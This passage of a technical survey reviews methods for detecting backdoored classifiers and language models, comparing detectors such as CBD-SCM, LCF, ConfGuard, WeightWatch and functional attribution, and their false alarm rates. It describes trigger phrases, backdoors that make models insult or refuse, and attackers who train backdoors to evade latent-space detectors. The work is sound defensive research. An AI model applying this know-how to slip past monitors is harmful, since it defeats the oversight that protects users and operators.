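The last column matters because CBD-SCM, with 1,000 validation examples and a 1% target, defaults to the highest validation score as its threshold, which gives an average false alarm rate of 0.1% if the scores are exchangeable. Under these assumptions, the AUROC of 0.92 for TaCT on CIFAR-10 would mean that the method catches about one triggered image in eight. The true rates could be higher or lower, since they depend on the upper tails of the two distributions. Xian and colleagues plotted full curves of detection against false alarms for some experiments, and on Tiny ImageNet they report a clear advantage over other methods at low false alarm rates. For CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, though, their main results are AUROCs.

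More recent work measures detection at a fixed false alarm rate. In *IDEA*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested a Mahalanobis score with a conformal threshold on a model that operates apps from screenshots, rather than on a classifier. At a target false alarm rate of 5%, the score flagged at least 98% of triggered steps for every attack, but at 1% it failed against a patch placed at random positions on the screen.

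### A rerun on text classifiers

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct later test in *SAFER*. They put four kinds of backdoor into BERT, RoBERTa and Pythia-1B models they had trained to classify Yelp reviews, news articles (AG News) and offensive posts (HSOL). The triggers were a rare word, an inserted sentence, a writing style such as that of the Bible, and an unusual sentence structure. They fitted SCM, one of their baselines, on half of the clean data and calibrated it on the other half.

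They report the share F of accepted inputs that were triggered, and the share P of clean inputs that the detector accepted. Since 20% of the test inputs carried a trigger, the share of triggered inputs that got through is

4PF / (1 − F).

For the rare word on AG News with BERT, F was 0.208 and P was 0.952, so the missed share comes to about 1.00. Practically every triggered input passed, although the detector flagged 4.8% of clean ones. The same calculation gives these approximate detection rates for BERT:

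| Dataset | Rare word | Inserted sentence | Writing style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 63% | 3% | 14% | 86% |
| AG News | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| HSOL | 38% | 0% | 7% | 4% |

The detector flagged between 4.5% and 7.5% of clean inputs in these tests, so in more than half of them, flagging inputs at random at the same rate would have caught more triggered texts. By this measure, the triggered texts must have looked more normal than the average clean text. Results for RoBERTa were similar, except that the detector caught 98% of inputs with the writing-style trigger on Yelp. With Pythia, it caught every triggered input on Yelp for all four attacks. On the other two datasets, it caught almost none of the inputs with the rare word or the inserted sentence, and between about 2% and 97% of those with the writing-style and sentence-structure triggers.

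The rerun is not an exact replication. It used different datasets and mostly different attacks. Hu and colleagues' formula for the Mahalanobis score also has no shrinkage, whereas Xian and colleagues used a β of 0.7 for text. Without shrinkage, a noisy covariance estimate could explain some of the failures. It is unlikely to be the main cause, because AG News had some of the worst results despite having by far the largest validation set, with 7,600 examples. The rerun is strong evidence that good separation on a few benchmarks does not carry over to other text classifiers.

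The threshold is also part of the problem, because one set from clean data alone can miss triggered inputs even when the score is informative. Hu and colleagues tried the same conformal threshold with a second score, which counts how many activations fall outside their usual range. For the inserted sentence on Yelp with BERT, it caught about 6% of triggered inputs and flagged 0.7% of clean ones. With the same score, their own decision rule, which also uses the scores of incoming queries, caught about 61% of triggered inputs and flagged 1.8% of clean ones.

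### What leads on the image benchmarks now?

Detectors that follow a query through several layers have done well in tests on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB with far less clean data. *TED++* tested nine attacks on ResNet18 using five clean images per class (50 for CIFAR-10 and 215 for GTSRB). Its average AUROC was 0.97 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on GTSRB, rising to 0.99 and 0.98 with 20 images per class. The strongest baseline on CIFAR-10 was IBD-PSC, which amplifies a model's internal activations and checks whether its prediction stays the same. It averaged 0.89 on CIFAR-10 but scored only 0.49 against the TaCT attack on GTSRB.

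*TED++* did not include CBD-SCM among its baselines, so the two methods can only be compared using results from separate papers. TED++ scores higher than CBD-SCM for TaCT on GTSRB (0.92 against 0.71) and lower for WaNet (0.91 against 0.99). But both papers also tested STRIP, and their results for it are very different. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, Xian and colleagues report an AUROC of 1.0 for STRIP, while *TED++* reports 0.64. For Adaptive Patch on GTSRB, the figures are 0.33 and 0.99 respectively. When one detector's results vary this much on nominally the same attacks and datasets, differences in how researchers trained the models or ran the detector can easily outweigh the difference between two detectors, so these numbers can't be used to rank CBD-SCM against newer methods.

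*SCR* (2026) reports detecting an average of 99.7% of poisoned samples on CIFAR-10 with 2.0% false alarms, and 99.8% on Tiny ImageNet with 0.2%. TaCT on CIFAR-10 was again harder, with 99.8% detection but 5.9% false alarms. These figures are better than any earlier ones for the same datasets, but they measure how well the method finds poisoned samples, not how well it would screen a deployed model's queries, as CBD-SCM does.

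Benchmark results can also depend on properties of the data unrelated to the trigger. *RPP* (2026) studied datasets in which some classes have many more examples than others. For BadNets, TED, the predecessor of TED++, had a detection rate of 100% with 2.9% false alarms in one setting and 47% with 12.6% false alarms in another.

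## Does the approach work on large language models?

Detectors that use a language model's latent representations can stop most triggered prompts, but their false alarm rates differ widely. The largest test covered here applied one such detector, LCF, to 56 backdoored models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. With LCF, the attack succeeded on at most 5% of triggered prompts for 49 of the models, but LCF also refused about one clean prompt in seven. LCF sets its threshold from clean examples, as conformal methods do, but it has no conformal guarantee.

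### Labels, tokens and layers

A backdoor in a classifier usually forces one label, so a defender can compare each query with clean examples of the predicted class. A general assistant has no such classes, and its attacker may want an insult, a refusal, a malicious command or bad advice that varies with the question. *Microsaccade-Inspired Probing* (2025) says this flexibility makes detection significantly harder. Wang and colleagues think the larger output space helps the defender, because a memorised sentence stands out more than a wrong label. Both views are reasonable, since the first concerns backdoors whose output depends on context and the second those with a fixed output.

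The defender also has far more representations to choose from. A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a vector called a hidden state for every token. A 100-token prompt in a 32-layer model produces 3,200 hidden states. In Llama-3-8B, each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers.

LCF uses the hidden state of the prompt's last token. In these models, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and earlier ones, so only the last token's state can reflect the whole prompt. Using it also lets LCF flag a query before the model produces any output. But a backdoor that takes effect only later in the answer may leave little trace in that state.

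### What is a clean prompt?

The clean distribution for a traffic-sign classifier is fairly concrete, since it consists of photographs of signs taken by a car's camera. A general assistant receives questions, code, long documents and attempts to get around its safety rules, in proportions that differ between services. In practice, the clean distribution has to be the traffic that the operator expects, and a bound on false alarms covers only that mixture. The bound is also an average, so a 5% false-alarm rate could mean that the detector flags half of the prompts in a language that makes up a tenth of the traffic, and no others.

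Testing on a narrow set of clean prompts can make a detector look better than it is. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) simulated ordinary traffic with a mixture of WildChat and UltraChat, two large datasets of conversations with assistants, and used it to test an earlier detector called BEAT. At a 2% false alarm rate, BEAT caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts, depending on the model. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute BEAT's better published results to the choice of clean prompts. The original evaluation used 100 short prompts from UltraChat, whereas the mixture includes jailbreaks and instructional text that are hard to tell apart from triggered prompts.

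Jailbreaks are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. They carry no trigger, so they are clean by the usual definition, but an operator may still want them flagged. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) ran LCF on models without backdoors. It flagged 92% to 100% of one well-known type of jailbreak, and 27% to 92% of harmful requests that used no jailbreak. If such prompts made up 1% of the validation set and the detector scored them all above the rest, they would account for all the false alarms that a 1% target allows.

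### How LCF scores a prompt

LCF measures how much the hidden state changes from one layer to the next. Min and colleagues expect these changes to be smooth for a clean prompt and to jump when a trigger redirects the model towards the attacker's output. The method has five steps, the first four of which give the prompt a score:

1. At the last prompt token, compute the difference between the hidden states of adjacent layers, δ_ℓ = h_{ℓ+1} − h_ℓ, for every layer ℓ.
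2. In each dimension, subtract the clean mean μ_ℓ and divide by the clean standard deviation σ_ℓ. The length of the resulting vector is the layer's score, s_ℓ = ‖(δ_ℓ − μ_ℓ)/σ_ℓ‖.
3. Convert s_ℓ to a z-score, z_ℓ, by subtracting the mean of the clean scores at that layer and dividing by their standard deviation. This puts all layers on a common scale.
4. Combine the layers into one Mahalanobis distance, D = √((z − z̄)ᵀ P (z − z̄)), where z lists the z-scores of all layers, z̄ is its clean mean and P is the inverse of a shrunk covariance matrix.
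5. Refuse to answer if D exceeds a threshold, and otherwise let the model answer as usual.

All the clean statistics come from 200 examples. Step 2 leaves out correlations between dimensions because that is far too few examples to estimate a full covariance matrix, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries for 4,096 dimensions. Step 4 can include correlations because it uses one number per layer, so the matrix for a 32-layer model has only 528 distinct entries. The shrinkage follows the Ledoit–Wolf method, which also pulls the eigenvalues towards their average but calculates the amount of shrinkage from the data, so the defender doesn't have to choose β.

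To set the threshold, Min and colleagues leave out each of the 200 clean examples in turn, recompute the shrunk covariance from the other 199, and score the one left out. The threshold is the 90th percentile of these scores, which corresponds to a target false alarm rate of 10%. Running the detector slows the model by less than 0.1%.

### Results on 56 backdoored models

Min and colleagues combined four models with seven attacks and two tasks. The trigger makes the model reply with an insult such as "You are stupid!" in one task and refuse a harmless request in the other. The triggers include the made-up word "BadMagic", the phrase "Discussing OpenAI", the line "Current year: 2024", an archaic writing style and a particular sentence structure. One attack scatters several trigger words through the prompt, and another picks a trigger at random from a set. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded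 on 78% to 100% of triggered prompts.

The table gives the mean share of triggered prompts on which the attack still succeeded with LCF in place. The single-layer variant uses only the third layer from the end.

| Model | LCF, failed models left out | LCF, all 14 backdoors | Single layer, all 14 backdoors | False alarms with LCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 14.2% | 15.2% |
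| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.3% | 6.8% | 8.2% | 15.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.2% | 9.4% | 9.7% | 12.5% |

The second column leaves out one backdoored version of Llama-3-8B and one of Qwen2.5-14B. Both were trained to insult the user when one of several triggers appeared, and the attack still succeeded on about 77% of triggered prompts with LCF running. Min and colleagues excluded them because they also produced the attacker's output on clean prompts, so the behaviour did not depend on the trigger. No single layer separated triggered from clean prompts with an AUROC above 0.67.

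The exclusion is reasonable because a model that insults people who send ordinary prompts has no hidden backdoor, and a buyer would probably notice the problem in testing. But the detector's output did not show that it had stopped working on these models, and a defender cannot remove hard cases from the traffic. Someone deploying a model of unknown origin should therefore plan with the higher figures, 6.8% and 9.4%.

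Most of the remaining failures on Llama-3 came from two refusal backdoors. The attack still succeeded on 30% of triggered prompts with the scattered trigger words and on 12% with "BadMagic". Together, these two backdoors account for about three quarters of the 4.2% average. A classifier that Min and colleagues trained on triggered examples from other attacks reduced the average over all 14 backdoors from 9.4% to 5.6%. LCF's layer scores therefore contain some information that LCF misses, but a defender can't learn how to use it without triggered examples.

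CleanGen, a rival defence, compares the model's word choices with those of a trusted clean model. It reduced attack success to 1.3% on Llama-3, a lower rate than LCF achieved, but only to 3.7% on Qwen2.5-7B and 12.3% on Gemma-2. With CleanGen, between 1.6% and 3.6% of outputs on clean prompts were incoherent, which disrupted ordinary use much less than LCF's refusals did. However, CleanGen needs a clean reference model with a matching vocabulary and twice the GPU memory.

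Min and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how LCF works and trains the backdoor to keep its score low. Such an attacker can evade LCF at least partly, and the extent depends on the trigger and how hard the attacker trains against the score. The single-layer variant was much easier to evade.

### Which layer should the detector read?

The best layer depends on both the model and the attack, so a defender who has never seen the trigger can't tell which layer to pick. On Gemma-2, the best layer was in the last third of the network for 11 of the 14 backdoors. On Llama-3, it was in the middle third for seven, and it ranged from layer 3 to layer 29.

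Reading one fixed layer is therefore risky. On Qwen2.5-7B, one refusal backdoor succeeded on 70% of triggered prompts against the single-layer variant, while LCF stopped it completely. On Gemma-2, where the signal consistently appeared in late layers, the single layer did slightly better than all layers combined. It also did much better on the scattered trigger words in Llama-3, with 0.5% attack success instead of 30%, because layers that carry no signal add noise to the combined score. Using all layers loses some detection when the fixed layer carries the signal, but it avoids the worst failures.

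Choosing which token to test carries a similar risk. Zhong and Raghunathan's detector examines every token, including those in the answer. For one backdoor, it flagged 27% of triggered prompts before the model began to answer and 67% once the answer was complete. For most of their other backdoors, the prompt alone was enough to detect them.

### Why were there too many false alarms?

LCF's false alarm rate exceeded its 10% target for 53 of the 56 backdoored models, with averages between 12.5% and 15.7%. At 15.7%, a service that receives 100,000 clean prompts a day would refuse about 15,700 of them.

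Min and colleagues attribute the excess to random variation in a calibration sample of 200. Chance could explain a single high result. With 200 calibration examples, the true false alarm rate has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, and measuring it on 200 test prompts adds an error of similar size, for a combined standard deviation of about 3 points. But chance should lower the rate about as often as it raises it. However, the 56 results may not be independent, since the models may well have shared clean prompts, and one unlucky sample could then have raised many of the rates at once.

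Their own experiments on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document, make bad luck an unlikely explanation. They took 100 clean prompts for each of two settings, an email assistant and a coding assistant. They calibrated LCF on 80 prompts, tested it on the other 20, and rotated the groups until they had tested all 100. An unusual sample can't raise the rate much, because every prompt is used for both calibration and testing. If the score had been fixed in advance and the groups were random, LCF would have flagged about 11 of the 100 prompts, give or take one or two. In eight such tests, it flagged 13 to 19, with an average of 15.

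A more likely cause is that the leave-one-out step is incomplete. Min and colleagues describe recomputing only the covariance between layers. The means and standard deviations in steps 2 and 3 still come from all 200 examples, including the one being left out, so calibration examples look slightly more normal than new clean prompts. For Gaussian data, the average squared distance in step 2 is 0.5% below the number of dimensions for a calibration example and 1.5% above it for a new clean prompt.

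That 2% gap could be large enough to matter. If all 4,096 dimensions varied independently, it would equal 0.9 standard deviations of a layer's squared distance. Real dimensions are correlated, so the gap is smaller relative to the spread, but it has the same sign at every layer. With 32 uncorrelated layers, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations at each would raise a 10% false alarm rate to about 13%, and a shift of 0.3 would raise it to about 18%. The layers are correlated too, so this calculation shows only that the effect could be the right size. Recomputing every statistic for each left-out example would test the explanation directly.

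A mismatch between calibration and deployment data can raise the rate further. Min and colleagues found that calibration on general instruction prompts did not transfer to the email or coding settings, so they recalibrated LCF for each.

### Does LCF have a conformal guarantee?

The procedure has no guarantee, and Min and colleagues do not claim one. The score depends on the same 200 examples that set the threshold, so those examples and a new query are not exchangeable. Adding a complete leave-one-out step would make the procedure the ordinary jackknife, which also has no general guarantee.

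The defender could get a guarantee on the false alarm rate, without changing the score, by computing all the clean statistics from 100 of the 200 examples and calibrating on the other 100. For a false alarm rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence, the binomial rule puts the threshold at the 96th lowest of the 100 calibration scores, and the average false alarm rate would be 5%. LCF would then miss some triggered prompts that it now catches, probably more on Llama-3 than on the other models, where it separated most triggered and clean prompts well.

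Other researchers have used conformal thresholds with generative models, as Kou and colleagues did for a model that operates apps. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) applies conformal detection to a different problem, recognising new kinds of jailbreak in a stream of attack prompts.

### Watching the model's confidence

Wang and colleagues' detector, ConfGuard, uses the model's output instead of its latent representations. An attacker who poisons 10% of 10,000 training examples and trains for three epochs shows the model the same target sentence 3,000 times, but each clean answer only three times. The model memorises the target and later reproduces it with almost no uncertainty. ConfGuard raises an alarm when more than ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 0.99. It needs only the probability of each chosen token, which many commercial services provide, and it adds almost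 no delay.

Across three models, three datasets and five attacks, ConfGuard caught 93% to 100% of the outputs that contained the attacker's full sentence, with false alarm rates from 0.08% to 27.6%. Wang and colleagues chose its two fixed thresholds by experiment, and the method uses no clean calibration set. Fixed thresholds can't adapt to differences between models. On the same multiple-choice questions, the false alarm rate was 0.08% for one backdoored version of Llama and 22% for another.

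A conformal threshold would fix this weakness. The defender could use the longest run of near-certain tokens as the score, compute it for clean prompts on their model, and set the threshold by rank. The false alarm bound would then hold for that model and that kind of traffic, although the detection rate might fall where clean answers also contain long runs. The detector would still depend on the attacker wanting a fixed string, as in the experiments, where all three targets were fixed strings such as a command that downloads and runs a script.

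### Learning from a known backdoor

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) looked for a pattern that different backdoors share in a model's latent representations. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared clean and backdoored versions of a model on the same triggered prompts and found five features that changed strongly for at least two of three backdoors.

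These features appear to help cause the behaviour. Suppressing one of them reduced the success of an unrelated sentiment backdoor by 96 percentage points. The effect was weaker for a backdoor inserted by editing the model's weights directly.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a detection classifier on ten features from one known backdoor and applied it unchanged to other backdoors. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models. They set no threshold and report no false alarm rate. If clean and triggered scores were normally distributed with equal variance, these AUROCs would correspond to detection rates of about 10% to 34% at a 5% false alarm rate. A conformal threshold could be applied to this score, but at these rates it would miss most triggered prompts.

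### Thresholds from the range of clean traffic

Zhong and Raghunathan's detector, WeightWatch, comes closest to a conformal guarantee. It requires the original model that the suspect model was fine-tuned from. WeightWatch finds the 40 main directions in each layer along which fine-tuning changed the weights. For each direction, it records the lowest and highest similarity to clean activations, and it flags a prompt if the similarity falls outside that range for any direction.

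The false alarm bound comes from ranking clean prompts along each direction. After n − 1 clean prompts, the next clean prompt has about a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum in a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. This applies the argument behind conformal p-values to every direction at once.

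WeightWatch needs about 256,000 clean prompts to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 1% on a 32-layer model, because such a model has 1,280 directions. The actual rate was below 1% for every backdoored model. WeightWatch flagged at least 93% of triggered conversations for every type of backdoor but one, for which it flagged 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that two of that backdoor's trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the clean traffic and had widened the normal range. Detection was much better when they repeated the test with other words.

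WeightWatch also widens the range each time it flags a prompt, so its detection rates are for a trigger's first appearance. An operator who let the range keep widening could miss the same trigger the next time.

### Good scores with poorly placed thresholds

Keenan and colleagues let the user choose the threshold. They suggest either fixing the false alarm rate on the trusted set, for example at 5%, or adapting the threshold to the scores of incoming queries. Only the first option could support a conformal bound, and only if the user sets aside trusted examples that the score does not use as its reference.

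*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* scores groups of ten prompts and counts a group as detected if it ranks in the top 5%. This criterion suits an audit, in which someone reads the highest-ranked groups. It would be less useful as an alarm, because it would flag 5% of groups even when the model has no backdoor.

*STAR* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows how much detection can depend on the threshold. Its detector targets a different attack, which plants malicious reasoning steps in the prompt without changing the model's weights. The detector adds up how much more likely the prompt makes each reasoning token and raises an alarm when the total passes a preset threshold. In one test on Qwen3 8B with school mathematics problems, the AUROC was 0.9997, so some threshold would have separated attacked from clean prompts almost perfectly, but the preset threshold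 gave an F1 score of only 0.61.

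## What if triggered queries look clean in the latent space?

The bound on false alarms still holds, but the detector misses the attack. The detector relies on triggered queries having different latent representations from clean ones, and an attacker who controls training can shrink that difference. In published experiments, such attackers have made particular detection scores less effective without removing every trace of the trigger. One response is to test whether a query depends on the same parts of the model as trusted examples do, instead of measuring activations.

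### A limit on every test

Let P₀ be the distribution of clean representations and P₁ the distribution of triggered ones. The total variation distance between them, as *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) defines it, is

TV = sup over A of |P₀(A) − P₁(A)|,

the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event A. It is 0 if the distributions coincide and 1 if they do not overlap at all.

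For any test on the representation,

detection rate ≤ false alarm rate + TV.

This limit holds because a test with a fixed score and threshold flags the representations in some region A. Its false alarm rate is P₀(A) and its detection rate is P₁(A), so the two rates differ by at most TV. The validation set only affects the choice of A, so the limit holds for any validation set. It also holds for a test that flags partly at random, since such a test averages over several regions. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) quotes the same inequality as a known result in hypothesis testing.

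If the total variation distance (TV) between the latent distributions of clean and triggered queries is 0.1, no detector with a 1% false alarm rate can catch more than 11% of triggered queries. If TV is 0, the detector flags triggered queries at the same rate as clean ones, although the false alarm bound still holds. A defender who sees the detector flag 1% of traffic, as intended, therefore can't tell from that rate whether it can detect the trigger.

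When the target false-alarm rate is low, the limit on the detection rate is often higher than any test can reach. Suppose the trigger shifts a normally distributed representation by one standard deviation in a known direction. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.38, so the limit at a 1% false-alarm rate is 39%, but the best possible test catches only 9% of triggered queries.

Averaging the limit over all false alarm rates gives a limit on the AUROC:

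AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) uses this formula for the best detector of machine-written text. The formula also implies that, for an observed AUROC, TV is at least 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC)). A low AUROC does not prove that TV is small, because the score may be a bad one.

The same work shows that many samples from one source are easier to classify together than one at a time. By its argument, if TV is 0.1 for one query, it is at least 0.98 for a group of 1,000 independent queries. Grouping helps a defender only if an attacker sends many triggered queries and the defender can group them, but an attacker may need only one.

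### Can the two distributions really coincide?

The distributions of triggered and clean activations can't coincide everywhere in the model if the backdoor changes what the model does. The model computes its output from its activations, and no computation can increase the total variation (TV) distance between two distributions, so the activations must differ at least as much as the outputs. If a language model always insults the user after the trigger and never does so otherwise, the TV distance is 1 for the full set of activations that determine the answer. It can still be close to 0 for the part that the detector reads, such as one layer at one token.

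A large TV can also be useless in a classifier. Suppose 43 kinds of traffic sign are equally common, and triggered images have exactly the same representations as clean speed-limit signs. TV is then 42/43, or 0.98, because all the triggered images fall in one class and few clean ones do. A defender who guessed the target class could catch every triggered image at a 2.3% false alarm rate, but only by rejecting every speed-limit sign. In practice, a detector has to distinguish triggered images from clean images that receive the same label. The limit applies to that comparison too, and here the within-class TV is 0.

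Xian and colleagues tested CBD-SCM on GTSRB against two attacks that penalise latent differences between clean and triggered images during training. LIRA penalises the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far one distribution must move to match another. M-attack, which they designed, penalises the Mahalanobis distance, which their own score relies on. CBD-SCM still had higher AUROCs, 0.86 against LIRA and 0.82 against M-attack, than two other detectors. FREQ, which examines an image's frequencies, had 0.71 and 0.80, and SCALEUP, which multiplies pixel values, had 0.79 and 0.71.

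Xian and colleagues call this a slight dip from the AUROC of 0.99 for attacks such as BadNets, but the drop in detection may be large at a low false alarm rate. If clean and triggered scores are normally distributed with equal spread, detection at 1% false alarms falls from 83% to about 21% for LIRA and 15% for M-attack. On traffic signs, CBD-SCM had lower AUROCs against SIG and TaCT, which use no such penalty, than against LIRA and M-attack. The LIRA and M-attack results show that the score can withstand some deliberate attempts to evade it, but they don't establish a worst case.

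Later researchers have trained language models that evade several kinds of latent-space detector.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

In 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on AI alignment theory, proposed looking instead for outputs that a model produces for an abnormal reason, even if the outputs look normal. ARC called this mechanistic anomaly detection. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. Usually the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a thief plans to swap it for a fake, the model may predict exactly the same picture for a different reason.

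Under this definition, an input is an anomaly only when the model handles it in an unusual way, however odd or ordinary the input looks. ARC suggests backdoors as a clean test problem because the researcher knows that there are two mechanisms and which one each query uses. ARC also proposes a harder version, in which the defender must commit to a detection algorithm before the attacker decides how to insert the backdoor.

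The hard part is defining a "reason" precisely enough to compute it. ARC acknowledged that it had no adequate notion of explanation yet. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that the approach first needs better ways to decompose a network, because current methods identify the active features but not the active mechanisms, which the network's parameters implement.

Most researchers have therefore used unusual activations as a stand-in for unusual reasons. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested how well this works. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt named one group of characters and to follow a faulty rule when it named another. They trained the detectors on easy questions with names from the first group, then tested whether the detectors flagged the faulty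 rule on harder questions with new names.

No detector worked across all models and tasks. Averaged over the detectors, the AUROC for addition was 0.86 on Mistral and 0.93 on Llama, but for judging sentiment it was 0.49 and 0.53, about chance. Activation-based scores also tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks and layers. Across these, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis score correlated at 0.97 with those of a nearest-neighbour method and at 0.99 with those of a score that counts new sparse-autoencoder features. So a defender who combines two such scores may gain little.

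Activation-based scores had a correlation of only 0.60 with a score based on attribution, which estimates how much each part of the network affects the answer. Attribution did worse on average, but it sometimes beat chance where activations did not. Simply combining the two kinds of score did not improve results, so Johnston and colleagues show that attribution carries a different signal but not how to use it.

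### Perturb the weights and watch the losses

Keenan and colleagues built a detector on a related idea, which they call functional attribution. If two examples rely on the same mechanism, a small change to the weights that hurts the model on one should also hurt it on the other. Their method works as follows:

1. Split the trusted examples into a sampling set and a reference set.
2. Record the model's own output for each reference example and each query. This output takes the place of a label, so the detector doesn't need to know the right answer.
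3. Start from the trained weights and take many small, noisy training steps on the sampling set, with a pull back towards the starting point. Each step gives a slightly different version of the model.
4. At each step, compute the loss of every reference example and query, meaning how poorly the altered model predicts the output from step 2. Each example's list of losses is its trace.
5. Compute the correlation between the query's trace and the trace of each reference example, and average the results.
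6. Flag the query if the average correlation is low.

To follow the convention that a higher score is more unusual, the score can be written as

s(x) = 1 − (1/m) Σᵢ corr(trace of x, trace of zᵢ),

where z₁, …, zₘ are the reference examples. A clean photograph of an aeroplane may depend on the same wing detector as other aeroplanes, so their losses rise and fall together. A photograph that the model labels "aeroplane" because of a trigger depends on other parameters, and its loss moves more independently.

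For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues also tried averaging the correlations within each class and keeping the highest average, because a clean image should match at least one class well.

### Sharp and flat directions

They attribute the low correlation to the shape of the loss around the trained weights. Let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the trusted examples. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in the space of weights, and the eigenvalue λᵢ measures how strongly the loss curves along direction i. A small step in a sharp direction, where λᵢ is large, quickly worsens the model's answers to trusted examples, while a step in a flat direction hardly affects them.

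A backdoor must leave clean performance intact, so Keenan and colleagues argue that it has to concentrate in flat directions. They then approximate the perturbed weights as Gaussian, with variance

σᵢ = 1/(βλᵢ + γ)

along direction i, where β controls the influence of the trusted loss and γ the strength of the pull back to the trained weights. For small perturbations, each loss changes in proportion to its gradient. If two examples have gradient components gᵢ and gᵢ′, the covariance of their losses is approximately

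Σᵢ σᵢ gᵢ gᵢ′.

If clean gradients lie entirely in sharp directions and triggered gradients entirely in flat ones, every term contains a zero and the covariance vanishes.

Real gradients overlap, so Keenan and colleagues derive a weaker condition, R²A > 1. R is the overlap between trusted and clean gradients divided by the overlap between trusted and triggered gradients. A measures how much more of a triggered gradient lies in directions where the weights vary widely. They checked the condition on a network with about 12,500 parameters, small enough to compute the whole Hessian. Clean gradients had 90% of their squared length in 208 directions, compared with 1,605 directions for triggered gradients. R²A was 1.15.

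This is modest support. The condition assumes that all gradients point the same way along every direction, which makes the ratio of the clean correlation to the triggered one √(R²A). An R²A of 1.15 makes the clean correlation only 7% higher. A wide separation would have to come mostly from triggered gradients pointing in unrelated directions. Keenan and colleagues observed this in the small network but did not derive it.

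The Gaussian approximation also requires a Hessian with no completely flat directions, but the Hessians of real neural networks have them. Keenan and colleagues acknowledge this, present the analysis as geometric intuition, and have not checked its assumptions on large models. The analysis assumes that a backdoor must sit in flat directions, which is uncertain because a trigger could feed into features that the model also uses for clean inputs. The argument is a plausible reason to expect the method to work on ordinary backdoors, but it doesn't guarantee a detection rate.

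### Does it catch what latent scores miss?

The experiments are stronger evidence than the theory. Keenan and colleagues compared functional attribution with the four latent-space scores discussed earlier. These are the AUROCs after full training:

| Model and backdoor | Mahalanobis | Best of the four latent scores | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed tag | 0.94 | 0.97 (TED) | 1.00 |
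| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed tag | 0.97 | 0.98 (VAE) | 0.99 |
| Gemma 2 2B, user's profession | 0.55 | 0.76 (TED) | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed tag, obfuscated | 0.66 | 0.91 (TED) | 1.00 |

On the fixed tag, functional attribution outperformed Mahalanobis mainly earlier in training. After 1,024 examples, only 48% of triggered prompts set off the backdoor in Llama. On those prompts, functional attribution had an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.79 for Mahalanobis. After full training, its gains were larger on the contextual trigger (the user's profession) and on the obfuscated model, whose training penalised activations that a Mahalanobis detector could recognise as triggered.

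TED reads the same layers as the Mahalanobis score, and its AUROC of 0.91 on the obfuscated model implies, by the formula above, a TV of at least 0.58 in those layers. So the obfuscation left a good deal of information about the trigger in the latent space that the Mahalanobis score did not detect. Keenan and colleagues are right that latent-space detectors share a vulnerability, but this model fully demonstrates it for only some of them.

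The near-perfect results also have a possible confound. Functional attribution computes the loss on the text the model generated, and every triggered answer in these tests was the same short insult. Its trace might differ from those of ordinary answers merely because the text is unusual. A further experiment partly addresses this by using a quirky model that answered only "True" or "False" to addition problems. A variant of the method that compares all test queries with one another separated the model's two characters perfectly. But addition is an easy case, and in Johnston and colleagues' tests the Mahalanobis score also reached 1.00 on it with Llama after combining layers.

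A backdoor that changes the content of otherwise normal answers would be a better test.

### Image benchmarks

On BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues report the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER):

DER = (1 + reduction in attack success − loss of clean accuracy) / 2,

where negative changes count as zero. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. If the attack always succeeds without a defence, a detector's DER is roughly (1 + detection rate − false alarm rate)/2, so it measures the same difference between rates that TV limits.

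Averaged over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, the best version of functional attribution that judges queries one at a time had a DER of 0.93, meaning its detection rate exceeded its false alarm rate by about 86 percentage points. STRIP, the strongest of seven other defences, had a DER of 0.83, a gap of about 67 points. A version of functional attribution that analyses all queries together reached 0.97. The benchmark didn't include CBD-SCM, so it doesn't show whether functional attribution beats CBD-SCM on images.

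The averages are less useful to a defender because Keenan and colleagues chose each detector's threshold to maximise its DER, which requires triggered examples, and because the best version varied. Against the Blended attack on GTSRB, the plain average of correlations had a DER of 0.996 and the class-based version 0.70. Against the BPP attack on Tiny ImageNet, both had 0.50, no better than no defence, while a version that also penalises differences in the size of the losses had 0.77. A defender without triggered examples can't tell which version works best on their model.

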